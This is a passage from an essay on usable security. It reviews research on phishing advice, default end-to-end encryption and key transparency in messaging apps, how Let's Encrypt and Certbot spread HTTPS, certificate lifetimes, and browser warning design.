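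The calculation is similar for money. Herley puts annual US phishing losses at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents is the pay for less than three minutes of work. Banks usually cover the losses, so most users stand to lose even less.

The conclusion about daily vigilance doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If checking took only five seconds a day, people would still lose about 14 times as much time to it as to phishing. It would break even at 0.36 seconds a day. Even if Herley's loss estimates were ten times too low, checking for a minute a day would still take more time than it saved.

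The argument is much weaker against advice that people only have to follow once. Suppose two-step verification takes ten minutes to set up, lasts five years and adds almost no time to each sign-in. That averages two minutes a year, close to the 2.22 minutes at stake, so a modest error in either estimate could reverse the conclusion.

The victim rate also reflects the care people already take. If everyone stopped being careful, more people would fall for phishing. Herley's figures can therefore show that additional advice isn't worth the effort, but not that existing caution is worthless.

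A bigger problem is that the calculation covers consumers, whereas a mistake at work may harm many other people. US healthcare organizations reported more than 725 large data breaches in 2023, covering over 133 million records. A nurse could rationally ignore the advice because doing so may save her time without harming her, but the overall outcome could still be bad because her patients may lose their privacy.

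People also don't seem to weigh effort against benefit quite as Herley suggests. According to Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor*, researchers from Google and the University of California found that only 3.1% of people turned on two-factor authentication after recovering a hijacked Gmail account. These people knew the harm an attack could do. They may have decided that the extra step still wasn't worth it, or they may not have known about it. By contrast, a statement quoted in *Two-factor Authentication* says that nearly a quarter of a million accounts added the second step in the two days after news broke that the journalist Mat Honan had been hacked, though the average user's risk had hardly changed. Herley's argument is therefore better for judging whether advice deserves people's time than for explaining why they ignore it.

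### A rule for choosing

Herley's test should apply to defaults too, and it should count the harm they do to people they don't suit. Suppose a second sign-in step halves the losses from phishing, saving an average of five hours for each person who would have been a victim. If the step also locks out as many people as phishing used to catch, and each of them spends five hours getting back in, it saves no time overall. Google's decision to start with accounts that had a backup was therefore an important part of the design.

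This suggests changing the default when software can identify the safe outcome without user input and people can easily recover if the default is wrong for them. It also suggests using training for decisions that depend on something only the person knows, and teaching a specific action that takes seconds, such as pressing a reporting button.

Some cases have no safe default. A person with no second device might lose her account if Google required one, and Mardini and Kim acknowledged that the available options did not suit everyone. Similarly, an email filter strict enough to stop every attack would also block genuine messages. Software can still help by marking doubtful emails and leaving the decision to the recipient. In Lain's trial, employees who saw a short warning on each simulated email clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for a group of about the same size that saw no warnings.

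The hardest case is an email that appears to come from the chief executive and asks for an urgent payment. It may contain no link to block and no password form to disable, and software cannot determine whether the executive really wants the money sent. Lain's partner company tried to include a simulated attack of this kind, but it caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it. A finance clerk who gets such an email needs to know that she should phone the executive on a number she already has, and that nobody will blame her for the delay.

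## Remove the user's step: encryption in messaging apps

Private messages are well suited to encryption by default, because software can encrypt them without asking the user, and senders who don't need the protection lose nothing. Messaging apps now do this for billions of people, most of whom have never handled an encryption key.

In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Yen (2026) describes how this works in the messaging app Signal:

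1. When Alice signs up, her app generates a key pair and sends the public key to a central directory run by Signal.
2. When Bob writes to Alice, his app asks the directory for her public key.
3. His app encrypts the message with that key and sends it.
4. Alice's app decrypts the message.

Bob only has to type the message and press send. The app has taken over almost everything that PGP asked of its users:

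| Task for a PGP user | What happens in a messaging app |
|---|---|
| Generate a key pair | The app does it at registration |
| Publish the public key | The app sends it to the directory |
| Get each correspondent's public key | The app requests it from the directory |
| Encrypt with the right key | The app chooses the key |
| Remember to encrypt | The app encrypts every message |
| Keep the private key safe | The phone stores it, and a reinstalled app makes a new pair |
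| Check that a correspondent's key is genuine | Nothing, unless the user decides to check |

Bob can't encrypt with his own public key by mistake, as most people in the PGP tests did, because he never chooses a key.

Apple's iMessage has encrypted messages this way by default since 2011. The largest switch came on 5 April 2016, when WhatsApp finished doing the same for more than a billion monthly users. It adopted the Signal Protocol, an open-source encryption method from Open Whisper Systems, the group then behind Signal. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) describes a year of gradual work on versions for Android, iPhone, Windows Phone, BlackBerry and older Nokia phones. People with old versions still sent some unencrypted messages for a while. But once an app had seen that a contact could receive encrypted messages, it stopped sending that contact unencrypted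 ones, so an attacker could not force the conversation back to plain text.

Encrypted messaging also requires both correspondents to have encryption, which better PGP software alone could not have ensured. WhatsApp's users were already on the same app, so one company could use an update to add encryption at both ends of nearly every conversation.

### Trusting the directory

Bob's app relies on the directory to return Alice's real key. Someone who controlled the directory could return their own public key instead, decrypt Bob's message, read or change it, encrypt it again with Alice's real key, and pass it on. Neither Alice nor Bob would notice anything unusual.

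In terms of the yardstick, default encryption brings coverage and correct use close to 100%, but it doesn't stop this attack. That is a good trade-off for most people, because the attack requires control of the directory. *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* (Fischer, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no public evidence WhatsApp has ever tried it. But a journalist whose government might put pressure on the company has more reason to worry.

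The traditional defence is an authentication ceremony, in which two people manually check that they hold each other's true public keys. In WhatsApp, they scan a code from each other's screens or compare 60 digits, for example over the phone. If the directory has given either of them a false key, the codes won't match.

Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested whether people could do this. They recruited 36 pairs of friends and asked one person in each pair to send the other a credit card number using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. The pairs had to make sure they were really talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages.

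The first 12 pairs heard only about the threats. Across the three apps, they found and completed the ceremony 14% of the time. Most pairs tried to identify each other through video calls or questions only a friend could answer. These are sensible ways to recognize a friend, but they don't reveal a false key, because an attacker in the middle can relay the friend's real answers.

The other 24 pairs first read slides explaining that they had to confirm they saw the same key, but not where to find it. Their success rate was 79%, ranging from 63% for Messenger to 96% for Viber, which started a phone call and displayed the key during it. However, the researchers could not tell whether participants understood what the ceremony protected them from. Many participants sent the key through the app itself, sometimes as text, which an attacker who controlled the conversation could alter.

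Participants took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the ceremony and another 7.8 to complete it. The paper originally reported that the ceremony was significantly faster to find in some apps, but *Errata Slip* (2017) withdrew that result. The correction did not change the success rates or the finding that participants completed the ceremony faster in Viber than in WhatsApp.

The 79% shows that people can complete the ceremony, but it is a poor guide to how many would, because people don't normally read slides about keys before sending a message. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, a follow-up by the same team, tested putting the prompt in the app instead. With the modified Signal, 90% of participants succeeded, compared with 30% using the existing design.

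Even if everyone could find the ceremony, it would take too much time. Two people have to repeat it whenever either of them gets a new key, for instance by reinstalling the app. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, points out that a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs. At 7.8 minutes each, verifying all of them would take over 640 hours of conversation. Practice would shorten that, but not enough to make the total reasonable. Fischer's team cite an argument by Wu and colleagues that ordinary users are right to skip the ceremony because the attack is so unlikely. Herley reasoned the same way about phishing advice.

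### Would people choose the less secure design?

Some experts argued against recommending any app with a central directory. In *An Inconvenient Trust*, Bai, Kim and colleagues (2016) asked 52 people what they thought of the tradeoff. Each participant sent encrypted email in two ways, using nearly identical software. In one, they exchanged keys with their correspondents by hand, as in PGP. In the other, they registered with a directory that supplied everyone's keys. The researchers also explained how an attacker could defeat each system.

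Participants found manual exchange much more cumbersome. They also thought it was safer, though by less than an expert might expect. Of the 52 participants, 48 agreed that manual exchange protected their privacy, and 38 said the same of the directory. More than half worried that the channel they used to exchange keys was insecure, and some expected to make mistakes. These concerns were reasonable, given how poorly people had done with PGP.

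Similar numbers of people were willing to use manual exchange (27) and the directory (23), but for different purposes. Sixteen of the 27 would reserve manual exchange for very private information, and only one would use it for everyday email. People generally considered the directory good enough for ordinary messages.

The researchers concluded that designers should encourage wide use of imperfect encryption. Their results support this, with two reservations. The participants were mostly young, 40% had technical jobs or degrees, and all had just received an explanation of the risks. The researchers also didn't ask them to compare the directory with unencrypted email, which most people would otherwise have used. Only five participants made that comparison unprompted, and they said the directory was an improvement.

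### Key transparency

Key transparency keeps the convenience of a directory without requiring users to trust it completely. The company maintains a public, audited log of which key belongs to which account, so software can detect a swapped key. Yen's explanation of Signal's version shows why it needs several parts.

The server adds an entry to the log whenever someone registers or changes a key, and must never alter or remove an earlier entry. To find Alice's key, Bob's app asks the server to search the log and return the records it consulted, so the app can check the result. The search starts in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeats on the remaining half. Searching a billion entries takes at most 30 steps, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

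The server can still add a false key for Alice to the log, so her app regularly looks up her entry, following the same path through the log as Bob's app does. If it finds a key that she didn't create, she can warn him.

The server might try to avoid this by keeping two logs, one with the real key for Alice and one with the false key for Bob. Outside auditors make that difficult by checking that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one. They sign each version once, so the server can't get valid signatures for two conflicting versions. The auditors don't know which key is really Alice's, so she still needs to do her own checks.

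An attacker could also insert a false key and restore the real one later, so Bob's app has to look up Alice's key more than once to notice that it changed.

The idea goes back to CONIKS, which Melara and colleagues published in 2015. According to Fischer and colleagues, each user's app had to check that user's entry in every published version of the log. A later design, SEEMless, let apps check at any time but required a trusted auditor. Another, Parakeet, was meant to serve billions of users and reduced storage by deleting obsolete entries.

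WhatsApp based its system mainly on Parakeet and was the first popular messaging app to introduce one. Apple followed with Contact Key Verification, which it describes in *Advancing iMessage security*, and Signal released its version in August 2026. The three systems differ in how much they leave to the user:

| | WhatsApp (2024 version) | iMessage (at launch) | Signal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a contact's key | User opens a verification screen | Automatic, if the user turns the feature on | User taps a button |
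| Checking one's own key | Only when the user checks a contact | Automatic, if the user turns the feature on | Automatic |
| Outside auditors | Cloudflare | None | Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

Meta said that the feature "requires no additional actions or steps from users". The calculation was automatic, but Fischer's team found that users had to open a screen for each contact to start it. The version they studied also had no way to look up past keys, so it would miss a key swap that an attacker had already reversed. Apple automated more, but an iMessage user gets a warning about a contact's key only if both people have turned the feature on.

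Signal's button can check a contact automatically only if the app has that person's current phone number. Signal hides phone numbers by default, so people who connected by username often have to compare codes by hand. This group probably includes many of the people with the most reason to worry.

### What a check can miss

Key transparency detects a false key but doesn't prevent one, so messages that Bob sends before anyone notices are exposed. When Bai's team described an audited directory to 24 of their participants, 15 said they would use it, but 10 were concerned about the delay.

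Bob's app also can't distinguish a key change caused by Alice buying a new phone from one caused by an attacker replacing her key, and a new phone is far more likely. WhatsApp processes tens of thousands of key changes a minute, or at least 14 million a day. If it notified people's contacts of every change, nearly all the notices would be false alarms. This may be why the version Fischer's team studied left the notices off by default, although without them users had no way of knowing when to check again.

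An attack can succeed even when the log is correct. If a thief takes over Alice's account, the log will accurately show the thief's key as the key for that account. The log also cannot detect spyware on her phone, an unprotected cloud backup, or a malicious version of the app. WhatsApp users who distrust the company's directory still have to trust its app, whose code is not public.

### When a check makes people feel less safe

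Fischer's team interviewed 16 WhatsApp users in Germany, aged 20 to 62, about the new check. They asked each participant to add a friend called Emma as a contact and run the check before sending credit card details to her. The researchers didn't explain the feature first because they wanted to see what people would make of it if they came across it themselves.

Some participants felt slightly safer afterwards, and others felt no different. Several suspected the animation was only for show, and one found the check too fast to be convincing. Users of the early Pwm email tool had similarly doubted that it was encrypting anything. Some participants felt less safe. One had assumed encryption was always on, and now thought he had to start it himself. Another said that discovering a security feature she had never used would make her wonder what else she had missed.

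The sixteen interviews show that a correct protection can mislead people about other protections, but they can't show how common these reactions are, especially since half of the participants were friends or relatives of the researchers. If someone concludes that WhatsApp is unsafe and emails her card number instead, the check has made her less secure. Several participants had already sent sensitive information by phone or email because they thought those were safer. An earlier study by Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues, *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools*, suggested that such choices might now be a bigger problem than getting people to adopt encrypted apps.

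Fischer's team recommend fully automating the check and interrupting people only when it detects an attack. They also argue that checks protect people who never use them, because a company that might be caught has a reason to behave honestly.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how many people are targeted. Suppose one user in a thousand checks keys. If a company swapped the keys of 10,000 people, about ten of them would probably notice. If it swapped the key of one randomly chosen person, it would have a 99.9% chance of going undetected. Optional checks therefore deter mass surveillance well but do little to deter spying on individuals. Signal's automatic self-checks protect individuals much better, because the target's own phone looks for the false key even if she has never heard of key transparency.

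### Who made encrypted messaging common?

Usability research may not deserve the credit for this success, even though the apps removed the steps that researchers had watched people fail at. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK about the communication tools they used and those they had abandoned. Participants complained about usability, but it was not the main reason they stopped using a tool. The much bigger obstacles were that their contacts used other apps and that the apps could not communicate with each other. Most participants did not understand end-to-end encryption, so they had little reason to look for it.

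None of the 60 people interviewed used a PGP-based tool. They were mostly choosing among apps that were already easy to use, so this finding can't show that usability would have been unimportant if WhatsApp had made people exchange keys. More plausibly, ease of use was necessary but didn't attract users by itself.

A comparison within one company suggests that the owner's decision was crucial. In 2016 Facebook owned both WhatsApp and Messenger, each with about a billion users, and both apps adopted the Signal Protocol that year. WhatsApp encrypted every conversation, while Messenger encrypted only "Secret Conversations", which users had to find in a menu. Messenger may have been harder to convert, but the availability of good cryptography was clearly not enough to get every conversation encrypted. The Tom's Hardware article *Whatsapp Adopts 'Signal' Protocol For Complete End-To-End Encryption*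 attributed WhatsApp's choice to co-founder Jan Koum's personal convictions. Koum's own account of his motives is weak evidence, but user demand is a less likely explanation, given how few of Abu-Salma's participants understood the feature.

The protocol's engineers made that decision easier to carry out by supplying tested, open-source code and spending a year helping WhatsApp integrate it. Apple had encrypted messages automatically without them five years earlier, so their protocol wasn't the only way to do it, but it may well have let WhatsApp switch sooner.

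The influence of usability research on the 2016 switch is harder to establish. WhatsApp's design resembles Garfinkel's proposal that software should create keys automatically and notice when they change. But moxie0's announcement cites no user studies, and engineers could have learned the same lesson from trying to use PGP. There is better evidence of academic influence on key transparency. Meta credits CONIKS, SEEMless and Parakeet by name, and Apple uses a data structure from CONIKS. These are cryptographic designs rather than user studies, but both companies say they adopted them because comparing codes manually is a burden, a problem the ceremony studies had measured.

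## Automate the operator's work: Let's Encrypt and HTTPS

WhatsApp had encrypted its users' messages, but no single company could encrypt the web, because each site's operator had to obtain a certificate. Until the end of 2015, getting one usually took a lot of manual work. In 2015, browsers still loaded 55–70% of pages without encryption.

### What a certificate used to require

Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe the process as it stood in 2015. An operator had to:

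1. choose a certificate and pay for it, at an average of $178 a year from the five largest authorities;
2. generate a key pair and a certificate signing request, a block of text containing the site's public key and its address;
3. prove control of the address, for example by putting a file from the authority on the site or answering an email;
4. wait for the certificate, sometimes for days;
5. install it and edit the settings of the web server, the program that sends out the site's pages;
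6. do most of this again about a year later, before the certificate expired.

Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019) report in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* that operators in informal tests often needed one to three hours to obtain and install a certificate. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that operators had correctly configured only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers and had let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

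### Skilled people with two hours

Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, watched 28 students try to set up HTTPS in December 2015. They chose the students from the top scorers on a quiz about server administration, and 17 had set up HTTPS before. Each student played a company's administrator and had two hours to make a web server secure enough to pass an audit. The server ran Apache, the most common web server program. The mock certificate authority required only a valid signing request, which made the task easier than it is in practice.

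Four participants never got HTTPS working. The researchers graded the other 24 setups with the Qualys SSL Test, a public testing tool. Six got an A or A−, 16 a B and two a C. In all 16 setups graded B, the participant had installed the site's own certificate but not the intermediate certificates that link it to an authority browsers trust.

The signing request also caused trouble, and 19 participants had to create it more than once. Fourteen filled in the "common name" field, which is for the site's address, incorrectly. Six made a self-signed certificate and tried to upload it to the authority, including one who reported having recently set up HTTPS on Apache. Participants visited an average of 60 websites for help, and many complained of contradictory instructions. Two protected the private key with weak passphrases, "abc123" and "pass".

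Experience helped, but not enough. All four failures came from the 11 people who had never configured HTTPS, but 12 of the 17 who had configured it before still got a grade below A−.

The researchers write that the participants' helplessness surprised them. Yet 24 of 28 people did get HTTPS working, and a site graded B still encrypts its traffic. These participants could manage the basic setup but struggled to do it well. Ordinary operators might do worse, since the participants were top students who were told to put security first. The team also interviewed seven professional auditors, who said they often found weak default settings at companies and wanted servers to come with secure settings on. One of them recommended Caddy, a web server that obtains and renews its own certificates.

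### How ACME works

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public on 3 December 2015, gives certificates away and issues them without human involvement. To do so, its founders designed ACME, a protocol that lets a program on the operator's server deal directly with a program at the authority. It became an internet standard in 2019 and works as follows:

1. The operator's program generates an account key pair and registers the public key with the authority. It signs all its later messages with the private key, so the authority can tell that they come from the same account.
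2. The program orders a certificate for an address, such as example.com.
3. The authority replies with a challenge, which is something that only a person in control of example.com could do. Usually this means publishing a particular value at a particular place on the site.
4. The program publishes the value and tells the authority, which looks it up over the internet to check.
5. The program sends a signing request containing the website's public key. The authority issues the certificate, and the program downloads it.
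6. Before the certificate expires, the program orders another.

The operator may only have to type in the address. An impostor can request a certificate for a bank's site but cannot normally publish anything there, so the check in step 4 fails.

Someone who can redirect internet traffic between the authority and the bank can defeat the check by answering the challenge in the bank's place. Let's Encrypt has experimented with checking from several points on the network at once, which makes this attack harder. Aas and colleagues concede that there may be no complete solution, because a site applying for its first certificate cannot yet prove its identity cryptographically. Manual authorities relied on similar checks, so automation did not create the problem.

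### What Certbot adds

ACME supplies the certificate but does not configure the server to use it. Certbot, a free program from EFF, does both. It edits the settings of Apache and several other web servers, tests the result, and undoes its changes if a test fails. Its updates can change a server's settings in response to newly discovered attacks. Certbot was difficult to write because Apache and its main rival, Nginx, have no proper way for other programs to change their settings. EFF tested Certbot with users, including seven volunteers over video chat and visitors to its table at a hacker conference.

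*A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) compared Certbot with the traditional way of setting up HTTPS. Thirty-one computer science students set up HTTPS on a server twice, once each way, and half of them began with Certbot. The researchers did not select for skill this time. Participants could ask for help in a chat channel, but needing substantial help with a certificate step counted as failing it.

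| | Certbot | Traditional process |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained a certificate | 28 of 31 | 23 of 31 |
| Installed it correctly | 28 of 31 | 16 of 31 |
| Median time, for the 16 who managed both | 18 minutes | 65 minutes |

Twelve people succeeded only with Certbot, and nobody succeeded only with the traditional process. Certbot helped people with less experience most. Six of the seven people who had configured at least six web servers before succeeded with both processes, compared with only ten of the other 24.

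Two earlier small tests by Bernhard and colleagues were inconclusive. In one test, four of nine people succeeded with Let's Encrypt and none succeeded with a traditional certificate authority. In the other, three of five succeeded with each. Tiefenau's study is better evidence because it had a larger sample and each person tried both.

The cryptographic steps caused hardly any failures. All 29 people who reached the signing request in the traditional process completed it. People failed when configuring Apache, for example by writing a settings file that stopped the server from starting. Tiefenau and colleagues suggest that usable security research may have concentrated on the less important steps. But 19 people had struggled with the signing request in 2015, when the mock authority gave them no examples. The 2019 mock authority provided examples, and one participant said the task "basically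 was just copy pasting". Clear instructions probably made the signing request easier, while configuring Apache still needed automation.

Certbot also had faults. Many sites can be reached at both example.com and www.example.com, but 13 of the 28 participants using Certbot obtained a certificate for only one of the two, so visitors to the other would see a warning. Only 4 of the 17 using the traditional process made this mistake, probably because their instructions included an example with both addresses, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also found Certbot less transparent, and one called it a black box. An operator who doesn't know what the program changed may have trouble repairing the setup later.

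More people finished the setup with Certbot, and they finished in less time. Among the 16 people who managed both setups, the Certbot sites were no more secure than the traditional ones, with 13 of each earning an A or better.

Tiefenau's team doubt that Certbot's approach would work everywhere. Certbot can choose settings for the operator because experts agree on which ones are safe and it supports only a few web servers. A company's firewall is different because the traffic it should block depends on what the company does.

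### How far HTTPS spread

By February 2017, Let's Encrypt had 27 million active certificates. By January 2019 it had 91 million, 57% of all valid certificates that browsers trusted. Not all of these were in use. Tiefenau and colleagues cite a study in which only half the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate presented a valid one to visitors.

Over the same period, Chrome's telemetry (usage data that software reports automatically) shows the share of page loads encrypted with HTTPS rising from 30–45% in 2015 to 72–95% in 2019, depending on the platform.

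Aas and colleagues, most of whom helped found Let's Encrypt, credit it with significant growth in HTTPS deployment. Their figures support this for the number of encrypted sites, but not for the amount of encrypted traffic. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.7% of new HTTPS connections made by Firefox beta users. That would be about 3% of all page loads, while the share of page loads using HTTPS had risen by more than 40 percentage points. Connections aren't the same as page loads, and beta users aren't typical, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain. Most traffic goes to large sites, which mostly had certificates from other authorities.

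### Why it spread

Operators who ran Certbot themselves account for little of the growth in encrypted sites. In December 2018 and January 2019, half of the computers requesting Let's Encrypt certificates used Certbot, but their certificates covered only 11% of the site addresses. Certificates requested through a plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers, covered 49%.

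About 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Some, such as Squarespace and Wix, turned on HTTPS for every customer, so customers had nothing to install or decide. The hosting company also largely determined which certificate authority its customers used. At Squarespace, 97% of HTTPS addresses had a Let's Encrypt certificate, compared with nine out of 1.6 million on the server software of GoDaddy, which sells certificates.

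Hosting companies could get certificates for millions of addresses only because Let's Encrypt issued them free and automatically. Unified Layer, one such company, hosted almost 34 million addresses with Let's Encrypt certificates. At GoDaddy's 2015 list price of $69, those would have cost $2.3 billion a year. A bulk discount would have lowered the price, but nobody could have processed millions of signing requests by hand.

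There is less evidence on what either property would have achieved alone. StartCom, another certificate authority, began offering free certificates for non-commercial sites in 2011, but most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. This suggests that free certificates were not enough, although StartCom restricted its offer and charged for cancelling a certificate. Tiefenau's experiment is more informative about automation, because price played no part in it and the success rate still rose from 52% to 90%.

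Some of Let's Encrypt's growth came from sites that already had HTTPS. Of 94,000 consistently popular sites that used it in 2019, 75% had previously used certificates from another authority. These sites may have switched to save money or effort.

Pressure from browsers more likely explains the growth in HTTPS traffic, because it also affected large sites that could already afford certificates. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, a 2017 study using data from Chrome and Firefox, lists browser changes among the efforts to spread HTTPS, along with outreach and tools for developers. When browsers began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure", operators had a commercial reason to switch. But the label appeared while certificates were becoming free and hosting companies were switching, so we can't tell from the overall trend how much each contributed. Free certificates may also have made it easier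 for browser makers to put pressure on small sites.

The effect of surveillance fears is the hardest to judge. Aas and colleagues cite mass surveillance as one reason to encrypt every page. The two teams behind Let's Encrypt had joined forces by May 2013, a month before Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency, so the disclosures can't have prompted the project. The disclosures may have persuaded large sites to encrypt, but adoption totals don't show why sites encrypted.

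### Certificates that last 45 days

Certificates traditionally lasted a year or more. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days from the start, partly to push operators to automate renewal, since few would want to do it by hand every quarter. A short lifetime also limits the damage from a stolen private key. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but some browsers and other programs never check for revocation, so the thief may be able to use the key until the certificate expires.

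Once software could handle renewal, the whole industry could shorten lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted for a gradual reduction, as Techzine reported. Encryption Consulting gives the industry's steps, and Heise's *Web PKI* gives the dates for Let's Encrypt, which will stay ahead of them:

| From | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt's default |
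|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Operators have been able to choose 45-day certificates since May 2026, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* also lists an optional six-day certificate. Operators will also have to prove control of their domains more often. According to Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days by 2028*, the time Let's Encrypt can rely on a successful check will fall from the current 30 days to seven hours.

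An operator with a 47-day certificate has to renew it about eight times a year. A program that checks the expiry date can do this easily, but some operators have written scripts that renew on a fixed schedule. A script that runs every 60 days works with a 90-day certificate, and with a 64-day one it has four days to spare. With a 45-day certificate, it would leave the site without a valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60. webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026) describes the 64-day stage as a deliberate step that gives operators time to find and correct such scripts.

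### What can go wrong

Automatic renewal is more reliable than manual renewal, but it has to succeed more often. In 2019, 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired. If each renewal carried that risk independently, a site renewing four times a year would have an 11% chance of at least one lapse. With eight renewals, the chance would be 21%, about the same as the 20% of certificates that lapsed under manual renewal. But late renewals probably cluster at badly maintained sites, which would make the risk much lower for most operators. At any given moment, 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of HTTPS sites in general.

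The web has also come to depend heavily on one issuer, Let's Encrypt, whose parent organization had 13 full-time staff in 2019. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because of an error in some newly created intermediate certificates, according to Encryption Consulting. Existing certificates keep working during an outage, so a short one does little harm, but a long one would matter more as certificate lifetimes fall. If programs renew when a third of the lifetime remains, a site with a 90-day certificate can wait out a 30-day outage, while a site with a six-day certificate has only two days. Because ACME is an open standard, operators can switch to another authority that supports it, but they would have to arrange this in advance, and the other authorities would need enough capacity to take them on.

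The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it issues certificates to phishing sites. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS in 2019. Since a fake bank site can have a valid certificate for its own address, people who take HTTPS as a sign that a site is honest are easier to fool.

Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but it stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority can't monitor what a site publishes after it gets its certificate, and can act only against the whole site, so a news site could lose its encryption over one malicious advertisement. They have an interest in this conclusion, since policing content would be expensive and hard to automate, but the argument is sound, because browsers can check individual pages and block a dangerous one without affecting the rest of the site. More expensive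 certificates, for which authorities verify the organization's legal identity, didn't help much either, because people didn't notice or understand the difference.

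## Design the warnings that remain

Browsers can block a page known to be dangerous, but often they can't determine whether a page is safe. If a bank's site presents a certificate that the browser can't verify, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the bank may have forgotten to renew the certificate. Blocking every such page would cut people off from many harmless sites, and loading every one would expose some passwords, so the browser warns the user and lets her decide.

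### Passive indicators and active warnings

A passive indicator, such as a padlock or a small pop-up message, gives information without stopping what the user is doing. An active warning interrupts her and makes her choose whether to leave or continue. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared how well the two protect people against phishing.

The researchers told 60 people in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item on eBay, using their own email accounts and credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake order email that appeared to come from one of the two companies, then asked the participant to check her email. The link in the message led to an imitation sign-in page. For everyone except a control group, that page triggered one of the phishing warnings built into Firefox 2 or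 Internet Explorer 7.

| Warning | Participants | Followed a phishing link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning at all. It could take five seconds to appear, and if someone was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people in that group missed it at least once, and two never saw it.

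Firefox's active warning worked much better than Internet Explorer's, though both interrupted people. Familiarity probably explains part of the gap. Half of the people who got Internet Explorer's active warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired certificates, which people had learned to dismiss, and one participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those."

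Internet Explorer's active warning protected two people who never read it. They closed the window, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding that the website was broken. Closing the window was the obvious way to get rid of the warning, and it was also safe.

The groups were small and not randomly assigned, since participants used the browser they already had. The study's only passive warning was also badly built. But Egelman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overlooked or distrusted other passive indicators, so the problem probably isn't limited to this warning.

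### A million warnings and a hundred attacks

Even an active warning has little value if it is nearly always wrong. Suppose browsers show 1,000,000 certificate warnings, and 100 of them mark real attacks. These figures are invented, and Google's researchers can't tell how many of Chrome's warnings are real. If everyone heeds every warning, they avoid 100 attacks and abandon 999,900 harmless visits. Someone who saw one warning a month would wait an average of 833 years for a real one.

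Persuading more people to obey warnings doesn't improve this ratio. If they heed 60% of them, they avoid 60 attacks and abandon 599,940 harmless visits. At 90%, they avoid 90 attacks and abandon 899,910 harmless visits. Either way, they give up 9,999 harmless visits for each attack they avoid. By Herley's test, if each abandoned visit wastes a minute, heeding the warnings is worthwhile only if an attack would take more than about 167 hours of its victim's time.

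Two things would improve the ratio. People could learn to tell real attacks from false positives (alarms raised where there was no danger), or the browser could raise fewer false positives. Removing nine-tenths of them would cut the ratio to about 1,000 to one without requiring anything from users. Adrienne Porter Felt of Chrome's security team put the goals in a similar order. In the slides for a talk, *Improving SSL warnings*, her first goal is to warn only when the user is under attack, her second is for users to understand the warning, and her third is for them to follow it. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.)

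### Where the false alarms come from

To reduce false alarms, Google first had to find out what caused them. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) analysed about 361 million certificate error reports, collected over a year from Chrome users who had opted in. If Google's web crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, had recently encountered the same error on the same site, they blamed the site. Otherwise, they looked for signs of a problem with the user's device or network.

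This method identified a cause for 63% of reports. Half of those errors came from websites, and the other half came from users' devices and networks, which earlier studies had largely overlooked. The main causes varied by platform:

| Cause | Share of reports, Windows | Share of reports, Android |
|---|---|---|
| The device's clock is wrong | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| The site didn't send its intermediate certificates | 1.3% | 35.8% |
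| The certificate is for a different address | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| The certificate doesn't link to an authority the device trusts | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| The site's certificate is out of date | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| A company or school filter intercepts traffic, and the device lacks its certificate | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| A Wi-Fi sign-in page intercepts the connection | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Missing intermediate certificates were also the most common fault in the HTTPS setups that Krombholz's students built. Chrome on Windows could download the missing certificates, so visitors rarely noticed, but Chrome on Android could not and showed a warning. Google changed Chrome for Android to fetch them, which required nothing from users or website operators. By August 2017, missing intermediate certificates accounted for 3% of Android's certificate errors, down from 36%.

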